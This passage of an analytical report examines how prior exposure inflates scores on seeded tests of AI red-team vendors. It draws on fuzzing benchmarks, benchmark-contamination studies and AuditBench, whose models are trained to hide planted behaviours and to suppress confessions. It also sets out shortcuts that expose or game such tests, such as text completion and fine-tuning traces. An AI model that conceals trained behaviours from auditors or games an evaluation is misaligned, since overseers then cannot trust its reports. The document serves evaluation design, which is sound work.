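What a vendor remembers from a test counts as skill to the extent that it helps the vendor find more new weaknesses of the kind the buyer faces. Suppose a vendor scores 40% on a test, studies the debrief, and scores 70% when the organiser reuses the model. If it scores 45% on a fresh model with equally difficult weaknesses of that kind, then 5 of the 30 extra percentage points are skill and the other 25 are familiarity.

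Exam researchers use the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is supposed to measure. *Extending Differential Person and Item Functioning* (2017) applies it to the effect of cheating on certification exams, where a score may reflect how a candidate answered one particular set of questions rather than what they know about the subject.

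The family medicine exam allows this kind of split because the second attempt mixed repeated and new questions. Candidates' estimated ability rose by 0.187 logits (units of log-odds) overall, enough to raise a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to about 55%. The gap between repeated and new questions on the second attempt was only 0.029 logits, or less than one percentage point for the same candidate. So most of the improvement also appeared on questions the candidates had not seen, though some of it may have come from studying between attempts. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* calls the gap trivial for an individual but warns that a small group could gain much more through a "remember-research-retest" strategy. A vendor that has kept its debrief is in much the same position as that group.

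The rule is harder to apply when a memory is partly general, as with the tester who tries spreadsheets early because one worked on a previous test. Her report would look the same whether she had learned something useful, because spreadsheets often work on other systems too, or was only familiar with that test model.

A vendor may also notice that one organiser likes to plant weaknesses that depend on the user's employer, or learn to recognise traces left by the way it plants them. This knowledge will help on that organiser's next test, even if every weakness is new, but it won't help much on a bank's chatbot. A fresh test model from the same organiser would therefore overstate the vendor's skill, which is why the rule refers to weaknesses of the kind the buyer faces.

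Knowledge can also go out of date. Knowing an attack that worked on most models last year was a real skill then, but the attack may be useless once developers have fixed the flaw it exploits. A test model built last year still has that flaw, so vendors can keep scoring points on it with an attack that no longer helps their clients.

The value of a vendor's familiarity with a model can depend on the contract. If a bank wants one vendor to test the same chatbot every quarter, the vendor's memory of its earlier flaws is useful, because old flaws sometimes come back after an update. That memory would be of little use to a hospital hiring the vendor for the first time.

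## When vendors learn the planting method

An organiser that suspects vendors know its planted weaknesses can replace them, but this won't help much if it plants the new ones in the same recognisable way. Suppose it tests for data leaks by hiding a fake customer in each test application, and always gives that customer an account number beginning with 77. A vendor that has noticed the pattern can tell its tools to ask for such numbers. Inventing a new customer for every round then won't make the test any harder for that vendor.

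No vendor tests are public, so the best evidence on this problem comes from software testing. Researchers there planted thousands of bugs by one automatic method, and bug-finding tools then got better at finding them.

### How a short script defeats thousands of bugs

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that plants memory bugs in existing programs. The aim was to measure what share of bugs a tool misses, which requires knowing how many bugs there are. LAVA could plant a bug in a small program in about 15 seconds, whereas other researchers had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs.

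It runs the program on a sample file and tracks every byte of the file, looking for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. Then it picks a later point in the program and rewrites a line there. In the paper's worked example, the original line copies some data to a place in memory called d. LAVA changes the destination to:

d + (b == 0x6c617661) × b

Here b is the number formed by four little-used bytes of the input, and 0x6c617661 is the word "lava" written as a number. The comparison in brackets equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With an ordinary file, the destination is d + 0 and the program runs normally. If the four bytes contain "lava", the program tries to write about 1.8 billion bytes away from where it should, which will usually crash it.

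LAVA-M is a set of four small Unix programs with 2,265 bugs of this kind. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so a tool that guesses at random is unlikely to trigger one. In the first trial, a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes) found 16 of the bugs in five hours per program. Another tool, which analyzes the program's logic, found 27.

Two tricks make these bugs easy to find without knowing anything about a particular bug. One is to give the fuzzer a dictionary, which is a list of values to try. The program has to contain the number 0x6c617661 to compare anything with it, so a short script can read the compiled program and list all such constants. The fuzzer pastes them into the input at different places until one lands on the right four bytes.

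The other trick is for the tester to recompile the program so that it checks the four bytes one at a time. Each correct byte takes the program into code it hasn't run before. The fuzzer detects this, keeps the byte and moves on to the next one. At the right place in the file, this takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 4.3 billion. Replacing "lava" with another word makes no difference to either trick.

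Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA's creators, measured the effect in *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018). He ran AFL, a widely used free fuzzer, with a dictionary for one hour per program, and only one published tool did better. These runs found almost all the bugs in three of the four programs. The fourth, which holds 2,136 of the bugs, took both tricks and 24 hours, and he gives the result as 93.7% in one place and 81% in another. He didn't repeat the runs. He concluded that the "shelf life" of LAVA-M was more or less over about a year and a half after its release, and the exact figure hardly matters for that conclusion.

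The LAVA paper had already recommended a variety of triggers for any full-scale evaluation. The researchers had built two other kinds of bug, but the kinds interfered with each other when they put many bugs into one program, so they used a single kind in LAVA-M. An organiser with a deadline could easily make the same choice.

### Eight fuzzers and eighty years of computing time

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using over 80 years of processor time. Four of the programs came from LAVA-M and 16 from Rode0day, a competition that issued newly planted bugs in each round. In total, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the Rode0day programs.

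These bugs were new, but the competition's organisers had planted most of them with versions of LAVA. In day-long runs on the competition programs, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. The same script worked on each new program because it didn't depend on the values of the secret numbers.

Some of the bugs had a more complicated trigger. One of them crashes the program when three values from the input satisfy this equation, where C is a fixed number:

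x × y − z = C

A fuzzer can set y to 1 and z to 0, which leaves x = C, the same condition as in the old bugs. Bundt and colleagues saw several fuzzers simplify the equation this way. The new trigger still slowed AFL, which found this bug only in week-long runs and typically needed about three days. The fastest fuzzer typically took about 100 seconds.

The programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that were already publicly known, and no fuzzer found any of them. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because most of the real bugs show up only with a memory checker that the researchers had left off, and all 17 in one program needed command-line options that the trial didn't use.

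The bugs' positions are better evidence that the planted ones were easier. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs in one of those programs needed no memory checker, and a fuzzer had to get through at least two further functions to reach them. LAVA runs the program and plants bugs along the path that run followed, so they tend to end up near code that is easy to reach. A tester who knew this could ignore the hard-to-reach parts of a program and still score well.

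This shows that a tester can exploit a planting method, but not that the makers of these fuzzers tuned them to LAVA. AFL has supported dictionaries since January 2015, the year before the LAVA paper came out, and dictionaries have many other uses.

### The Angora case

Angora, a 2018 fuzzer with a near-perfect score on LAVA-M, was the only published tool that beat AFL with a dictionary. Its creators presented gradient descent as their main new idea. The technique treats a condition in the program as a slope and adjusts the input step by step until the condition holds. A student who hoped to improve on Angora read its code to see how much gradient descent contributed.

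*When Results Are All That Matters* (Zeller, Just and Greshake, 2019) reports that gradient descent contributed very little to the Angora fuzzer's results on LAVA-M. Random search did about as well. Angora began by extracting the secret number from the comparison and copying it into the input, and this first input met the condition in almost every case. Random search did worse only when the researchers replaced the first input with a random one.

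Zeller and colleagues found two problems with a comparison, published by Angora's creators, that favoured gradient descent. First, the test inputs came from an AFL run that had already solved the conditions random guessing could solve, which put random search at a disadvantage. Second, Angora's version of gradient descent included the copying step, so it could hardly do worse than the method that used copying alone. The creators agreed that copying solves such bugs immediately, but replied that gradient descent helps with other kinds of condition. Zeller's group could examine only the published code, because the creators never supplied the version behind their paper.

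It is unclear whether anyone tuned Angora to LAVA-M. *When Results Are All That Matters: Consequences*, a follow-up post, calls the match between what LAVA plants and what fuzzers such as Angora exploit "striking", and warns that researchers can optimise a tool for a benchmark "knowingly or unknowingly". But Angora's code allowed 376 attempts per condition, and on LAVA-M gradient descent either succeeded within 50 or failed altogether. Someone tuning it carefully for LAVA-M would probably have chosen a lower limit.

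Like Angora's creators, a vendor could score well on a seeded test and honestly but wrongly credit its new attack method. The high score also might not carry over to other systems. When Bundt and colleagues ran Angora on the competition programs, it was remarkably fast on one but failed to generate any new inputs on four others.

Zeller and colleagues recommend independent comparisons on programs the toolmakers haven't seen. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the dictionary worked just as well on unseen programs with LAVA bugs.

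### The same behaviours, planted differently

In AI models too, the planting method can matter more than the weakness. AuditBench is good evidence for this because Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour once with example conversations and once with documents. They combined each method with a milder and a stronger form of concealment training, the stronger of which also penalises confessions. They varied the methods because a single one might have made every model easy or hard to audit for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

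The combination of training method and concealment made a large difference to the AI investigator's success rate. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with document training and the milder concealment, compared with 22.2% with conversation training and the stronger concealment.

One tool did especially well on the document-trained models. It gives the model plain text to continue, without the conversation layout a chat model normally receives, and uses a second language model to write a wide range of openings. The document-trained models had learned their behaviour from accounts of fictional evaluations, so a model given the opening of a similar document may well write the rest, including the behaviour it is supposed to hide.

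With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Its success rate across all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. Both groups had the same behaviours and the same investigator. An organiser would give this investigator a score of about 85% if it planted behaviours only with documents, but about 31% if it used only conversations.

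For example, one behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the document-trained model with the milder concealment, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 using the text-completion tool.

The investigator did not know which planting method the researchers had used, and this seems to have hurt its results considerably. When it had a plain version of the tool and had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. It found the planted behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the full tool reliably exposed them. A vendor who knew that an organiser plants behaviours with documents would start with text completion and keep using it.

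AuditBench models also share a more obvious mark, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them all to play the same fictional AI system, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and restated this identity at the start of each conversation. A vendor that encountered PRISM-4 in one test would recognise it in the next, and could begin its plain-text openings with that name. An organiser can easily fix this by inventing a new identity for every model, as long as it also changes the training documents.

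The text-completion trick works only if vendors can send the model plain text. Many clients' chatbots accept only chat messages and add the conversation layout themselves. If the organiser gives vendors that kind of access, they can't use the trick.

### Traces inside the model

Vendors who can see a model's internals have another shortcut. An organiser usually plants a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model a short period of extra training. Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves a trace that shows even when the model is processing unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a way to read these traces.

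1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of web text.
2. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, for the first five tokens of every text.
3. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. What remained was mostly the effect of the fine-tuning.
4. They translated this average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "culinary".
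5. They also added a magnified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake-baking method.

One AI agent received the results and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. A second agent could only question the models.

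| What the agent had | Models whose broad subject it identified | Models it described in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39% | 1% |

Both agents could also question the original model, so the advantage came from the traces. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting is the cause. If every training example is about baking, the model does better in training by representing baking all the time, and it keeps doing so afterwards.

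A vendor needs the original model to subtract, and can download it if the organiser started from an openly available model. Hiding which version was used may not help. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten of their models, subtracting an earlier public version instead, from before the developer had trained it to chat, and the agent did about as well. A vendor who can tell which family a test model belongs to could therefore download a similar enough model from that family.

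A vendor might benefit from having the original model even without access to activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a method in which a language model describes the differences between two models' behaviour performed about as well as one that analyses their internals. They focused on unexpected changes, such as those between versions of a model, so the result may not apply to planted weaknesses that a model has learned to hide.

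Reading traces probably works less well on clients' systems than on seeded test models, which makes it less of a real skill. Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace, and that more realistic training on one professional field left a weaker trace than the training used to make test models. Even a clear trace would be less useful on a real contract, because only in a seeded test model is the subject of the fine-tuning also the planted weakness. If a bank has fine-tuned a chatbot on its own products, the trace will reveal a subject such as mortgages, but not where the chatbot is weak.

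### Hiding the traces and mixing the methods

An organiser can weaken the traces by adding unrelated text to the training material. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 pieces of ordinary text weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 pieces added, none of their agents, on average, did better than recognising the broad subject.

The added text can also weaken what the organiser is trying to plant. In one small Llama model, the traces vanished after the first 4,000 pieces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. An organiser who adds too much may end up with a weakness too faint to score. Minder and colleagues also say they can't be sure the method leaves no other problems behind.

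This might explain part of the AuditBench results. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed an equal number of ordinary conversations into the conversation training, but describe no such mixture for the documents. With the milder concealment, tools that read the model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models and made little difference on conversation-trained ones.

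The other remedy is to use several planting methods, as AuditBench does, so that no single trick works on the whole test. Mixing methods also helps the organiser interpret a score. If a vendor scores 85% on document-trained models and 31% on conversation-trained ones, its result depends on how the organiser planted the weaknesses. The organiser couldn't see this from an overall score of 58%.

But vendors can learn a mixture of methods too. If a vendor knows that an organiser plants half its weaknesses with documents and half with conversations, it can begin every job with text completion and, if it finds nothing in the first hour, switch to whatever works best against conversation training. Mixing then delays the vendor by an hour on the conversation-trained half and leaves its advantage on the other half unchanged. The organiser could add a third method, but new planting methods are much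 harder to develop than new weaknesses. An organiser can think of a new behaviour in an afternoon, whereas a planting method has to produce the behaviour reliably, keep the model from disclosing it and leave the model's other behaviour intact.

Choosing the hardest planting method doesn't fully solve the problem either. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment, nine of the twelve extra tools in AuditBench did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Such models would frustrate a vendor looking for shortcuts, but they might also hide real differences between good and bad vendors. Nobody knows which combination of training and concealment best resembles the weaknesses in real systems. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing on many kinds of model, and warn that results from a single kind can create false confidence.

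An organiser can at least try the known shortcuts before a vendor does. Dolan-Gavitt argues that if a fairly simple tool finds most of the planted bugs, whoever made the set has misjudged its difficulty. For an AI test model, the equivalent would be to give an investigator no hint of what the weakness is, and have them run text completion and, if vendors will see the internals, compare the model with the nearest public one. If that exposes the weakness, the organiser should plant it again in another way. The check will miss any shortcut that vendors have found and the organiser hasn't.

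## What benchmark contamination shows and where the comparison fails

AI developers often reuse benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and may run hundreds of models on the same one over several years. This has let researchers measure how reuse affects scores, though nobody has published such measurements for AI red-team vendors. The researchers have found that scores on well-known benchmarks are often too high, but that the ranking of the models mostly stays the same. If this also held for vendors, buyers could still use rankings to choose between them.

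Reusing a test can raise scores in two ways. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, which is benchmark contamination. Or a developer can keep adjusting a system until it does well on that test, even if the system never trains on the questions.

### How test questions get into training data

Contamination often happens without anyone intending it:

1. Researchers publish a benchmark, with answers, so that others can use it.
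2. People copy it into code repositories, forums and new datasets. Others write blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions based on its questions.
3. A developer collects text from the web to train a new model and removes passages that match known test questions. Reworded versions get through.
4. The model trains on the rest. It may memorise some answers, or just get better at that kind of question.
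5. The developer runs the benchmark and publishes the score.

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), the copying in step 2 happens quickly and shortens the time a new benchmark stays clean. Some contamination is deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists developers who include test questions to climb a leaderboard.

The filtering in step 3 catches very little. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Every question in one programming benchmark had at least one such passage, and so did 76% of the questions in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the passages.

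### How much contamination raises scores

One way to measure the effect is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that became a standard benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. To check that the two sets were alike, they asked people to pick out the one new problem among five. People succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In a separate check, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

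Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, and nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Leaks add least to strong vendors' scores for the same reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only repeat memorized answers.

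Memorisation did not fully explain the drops. Models that assigned a high probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the old problems a fairly low probability, so they may not have been in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

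The best-known evidence for current models concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault in the code, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID.

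The audit proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks affected, and a model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when taking the test. OpenAI did find signs that exposure helped, for a reason relevant to seeded tests. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws. Many of these had hidden tests that required something the task description didn't mention, such as a parameter called "edit_only" in one task. GPT-5.2 solved that task, and its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

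A seeded test can have the same flaw. If skilled testers could reasonably describe a weakness in several ways but the organiser credits only vendors that name the exact trigger, a vendor that has seen the answer key will pass and an equally skilled rival may not. Vague or overly strict scoring therefore makes leaked answers more valuable.

The audit recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found less contamination there. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, after the best pass rate on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Coding models improved a great deal in that time, so the rise may be largely genuine, but the scores alone can't show whether it is.

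To measure the effect of exposure directly, a researcher has to control what each model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared their results on each task. Models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, when they had not seen the fact, and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher when they had, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain persisted when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks, though restructuring reduced it in some cases.

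Perfect recall would have added 75 points. Training included each fact dozens of times, yet the models gained at most about a seventh of those points. The exact gain depends on Singh's settings, which scaled down the effect of the extra training, so it can't be used to estimate how much other models gain.

Training on some questions from a test can also raise a model's scores on others from the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data that included reworded versions of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a rate of 4 in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on questions whose equivalents they had held back. Gains of this kind mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. The researchers call the rate realistic because it matches what they found in Olmo's data, but they found no equivalents of MuSR questions there, so the rate must come from other benchmarks.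 The comparison benchmark for MuSR was also so hard that the model was nearly guessing, which would make any broader improvement hard to detect. If the result holds up, the effect resembles a vendor learning one organiser's habits.

### How repeated tuning works

Tuning doesn't require anyone to see the answers, only the scores:

1. A developer runs a system on the test and records the score.
2. They change something, such as a prompt, a setting or the training data.
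3. They run the test again, keep the change if the score went up and undo it if not.
4. They repeat this many times and publish the final score.

Some of the changes developers keep are real improvements, while others just happened to suit the test's particular questions, and developers can't tell which are which from the test itself. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end of the work. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a 2026 keynote to software-testing researchers, Böhme says that under continuous evaluation, where a toolmaker checks every possible improvement against one benchmark, the evaluations are no longer statistically independent. The tool's score may keep rising while its performance on a hidden benchmark built the same way stays flat or falls.

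The size of the test matters a lot here. Imagine a vendor with 20 versions of an attack tool, all of which really find 60% of weaknesses. It runs each version once and reports the best score. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the expected result is:

| Items in the test | Expected best score of 20 versions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 61% |

The vendor has gained 20 points on the smallest test by luck alone. A private test that allows one attempt per round would prevent this, but a published test model allows unlimited attempts.

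Large benchmarks have held up better under reuse than Böhme's argument might suggest, though the argument is sound in theory. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

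Tuning to the old ImageNet test was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy on the new one. The better models, which were mostly newer, tended to lose less, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning had been the main cause, newer models should have lost the most, because their makers had built on years of tuning to the same test.

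Recht and colleagues think their new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three new ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how readily people had agreed on what each photograph showed. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the old test to 2 points above it. An organiser who compares a vendor's results on old and new planted weaknesses faces the same problem, since a drop may only mean that the new ones are harder. The researchers also concede that tuning could have raised every model's old score by about the same amount, which their experiment would not have revealed.

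The order of competitors also held up on Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts a study in which Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted the ranking on hidden data very well, even though thousands of teams may tune to the same contest.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation. Image classifiers of that period were highly similar, so testing a hundred of them was a bit like testing a handful, with fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Organisers can also use algorithms that limit how much entrants gain by tuning to a hidden test, such as the one in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

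### When the ranking survives

Reuse changes a ranking mostly when competitors are unequally exposed. If every model has memorised the same share of a benchmark, all the scores rise and the order stays the same, but if only one model has memorised that share, it moves up the ranking.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) is the most direct test of whether contamination changes how models rank. It compared how 47 public models ranked on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, with how they ranked on reworded versions of the same questions. A model that had memorised the originals should do relatively worse on the reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical, and no model moved more than three places.

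The method could detect contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, one fell 17 places on the reworded version and another fell 10. Among the public models, a second check confirmed an advantage in only three of 188 model-benchmark combinations.

But the method can't fully support the title's claim. A comparison between models can't detect contamination that affects them all equally, as Xiao and Cheng acknowledge. Their evidence that contamination inflates scores comes from other studies and from the deliberately contaminated models. They also studied old benchmarks and models several generations behind those of 2026. Close rivals could also have changed places despite the high correlation, because the 47 models differ widely in ability. A shift of three places hardly affects the correlation, but it would matter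 to a buyer choosing between the top three.

Unequal exposure has very different effects. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data the site collected. Even a limited amount of that data could more than double a model's score on a test drawn from the same source. The researchers judged the resulting rankings unreliable.

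The earlier formula for a vendor's score shows how little unequal exposure it takes. Say vendor A has a find rate of s_A and no prior knowledge, while B has a lower find rate, s_B, and already knows a share f of the planted weaknesses. B's expected score is higher when:

f > (s_A − s_B) / (1 − s_B)

If A finds 60% of the weaknesses and B finds 55%, B needs to know just over 11% of them in advance to outscore A. In a test with 20 weaknesses, that means knowing three. The closer the competitors are in skill, the smaller the leak needed to reverse their ranking.

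Equal exposure also causes problems when a test is used for more than ranking vendors. Xiao and Cheng point out that people use leaderboards almost entirely for comparison, but an accreditor may set a pass mark. If every vendor already knows a third of the planted weaknesses, a vendor that would otherwise find 40% of them will score 60% on average. The ranking would be correct, but a pass mark of 60% would let through vendors it should stop. The score would also mislead a buyer who uses it to judge how much a vendor misses on real systems.

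### What carries over to vendor tests

The mechanisms behind contamination have close parallels in vendor testing. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types and argue that keeping a test private prevents only one of them, the leaking of the test questions themselves. Three of the other four could easily affect a seeded test:

- The source material is public. An organiser copies a planted weakness from a published incident report, which vendors have also read.
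- The pattern is familiar. The weakness is new, but it follows the same template as the ones before it.
- The system finds the answer during the test. A vendor's agent searches the web and comes across a description of the test model.

The fifth type concerns questions about events whose outcome became known after someone wrote the question, and planted weaknesses rarely work like that.

Angulo and colleagues also checked 41 documents that report or describe AI evaluations, and none dealt with all five types. Their two coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the more detailed results are unreliable. Their form for reporting contamination allows "unknown" as an answer, which would also be sensible for vendor tests because an organiser often won't know what a vendor has heard.

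The conditions around the test are much less alike:

| | AI benchmark | Seeded test of vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Often hundreds or thousands | Perhaps 10 to 20 |
| How answers usually travel | Scraped text | Memory, notes, debriefs, conversations |
| Who is exposed | Many developers, through much the same web text | Perhaps one or two vendors |
| Ways to check | Search the training data, or question the model | Ask people, who may have forgotten or may not tell |
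| Number of attempts | As many as the developer likes | Usually one per round |
| Contract with the test's owner | Usually none | Possible with every vendor |

With only 20 planted weaknesses, an organiser might not notice an effect as large as the biggest in the GSM1k study, because eight percentage points is fewer than two weaknesses. A vendor that finds 12 of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%, whereas the interval for the new ImageNet test, with 10,000 images, was within about a point either way. Each leaked item can also raise a score far more, since one known answer adds at most 5 points on a 20-item test but less than a tenth of a point on a test the size of GSM1k.

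Small tests can produce unstable rankings even without a leak. Böhme reports that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds on one set of programs is a noisy predictor of how many it will find on another. Ranking fuzzers by code coverage often predicted the second bug count better than ranking them by the first bug count did. An organiser who sees two vendors swap places between rounds shouldn't assume that either had inside knowledge.

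Human memory is also harder to examine than training data. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo's data for matching problems, and OpenAI could question three models for 15 turns on each of 500 tasks. Nobody can search a tester's memory, and a tester who remembers can deny it.

Unequal exposure is the strongest reason to doubt that the reassuring results from public benchmarks apply to private seeded tests. A published benchmark reaches most developers in much the same way, which helps to explain why their rankings hold up. A private seeded test reaches fewer people, but those people tend to work for particular firms. Keeping a test secret therefore reduces total leakage but makes any leakage more unequal, and only unequal leakage can put a worse vendor first. This doesn't justify publishing the test, since scores would then be a very poor measure of skill. But an organiser can't assume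 that a private test's ranking will survive a leak just because rankings on public benchmarks survive contamination.

People can also seek out the information they need, whereas a language model learns from whatever text its developer collected. Singh's models remembered only a little of what they had seen. A vendor's manager can call a former participant, ask which weaknesses were hardest to find, and write down the answers. Someone with that list can get nearly all of its benefit during the evaluation.

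Two differences favour the organiser. First, vendors get few attempts, so they can't tune to a private test the way developers tune to ImageNet. At one round a year, testing 20 versions of a tool would take 20 years. Second, an organiser can require every vendor to sign an agreement not to share what it learns and to name everyone on its team. The publisher of a benchmark usually has no contract with the people who copy it or the developers who later train on the copies. A contract can't make people forget what they learned, but it gives a vendor a reason to comply and can require the records an organiser needs to estimate exposure.

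### Vendors that use language-model agents

The benchmark evidence applies directly to a vendor that relies on AI agents, because the agents' training data may contain descriptions of the test model and the vendor can tune the agents.

Vendors can improve on a test very quickly. In July 2026 the co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that its agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. He called those benchmarks "useless". He was promoting his own product. The agents may have become that good, but the company might also have tuned them to the benchmarks, knowingly or not. An organiser who uses a published test model to assess such a vendor should assume that the vendor could have trained its agents on that model.

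If the vendor identifies an agent's underlying model and gives access to it, an organiser can at least prompt the model about the test, as OpenAI did in its audit. A model that describes the planted weaknesses without having been shown the system has clearly been exposed to them before. Failure to describe them is weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because prompting may not bring out everything it has learned.

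Many vendors probably build their agents on the same few commercial models. If one of those models has learned about a test, every vendor using it benefits, so their scores rise together and their ranking may well stay the same. Findings from public benchmarks are most likely to carry over in this case. Exposure becomes unequal when a vendor trains its own model on a private library of past attacks, especially if the library includes prompts that succeeded in an earlier round.

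## Detecting familiarity in a vendor's results

An organiser can't search a tester's memory, so it has to infer familiarity from what the vendor found and how. Comparing scores is the weakest method. Decoys and traceable variants can come close to proof, but only if the organiser builds them in before the test.

Much of the relevant research concerns exams. Johnson, Rankin and colleagues (2019) note that most of it uses large education and licensing programmes, although smaller certification bodies have the same problem. A test with six vendors is far smaller than either, so methods that need hundreds of candidates won't work there.

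### Comparing reused and fresh weaknesses

The organiser can put reused and fresh weaknesses in the same test and compare how many of each the vendor finds. A vendor that relies on memory should do worse on the fresh ones. Wang (2016) proposes this kind of check for exams such as the GRE, which reuse questions to save money.

The gap between scores on old and new questions can be very large. In *Caveon Speaks Out on IT Exam Security*, Maynes describes an IT certification exam that 93% of 598 candidates passed. Nearly all of those who passed would have failed if examiners had marked them only on the new, unscored questions mixed into the exam. Maynes was chief scientist at Caveon, which sells this kind of analysis, and he cites no independent check. Still, the new questions would have had to be far harder than the old ones to explain that gap.

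A vendor test will rarely be so clear. Suppose a vendor finds 10 of 12 reused weaknesses and 6 of 12 fresh ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. The vendor found 16 of the 24 weaknesses. If familiarity made no difference and all 24 were equally hard, the 12 reused ones could be any 12 of the 24, and there are 2,704,156 ways to choose them. The organiser counts the choices that include at least 10 of the 16 found:

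- exactly 10: 224,224 ways
- exactly 11: 34,944 ways
- all 12: 1,820 ways

p = 260,988 / 2,704,156 ≈ 0.10

An organiser should therefore expect about one in ten vendors with no prior knowledge to produce such a gap.

The opposite error is also likely. If the vendor's true find rates were exactly 83% and 50%, a test of this size would fall below the usual 5% threshold only about 43% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the organiser needs roughly these numbers:

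| True find rates (reused, fresh) | Weaknesses of each kind, 5% threshold | Weaknesses of each kind, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
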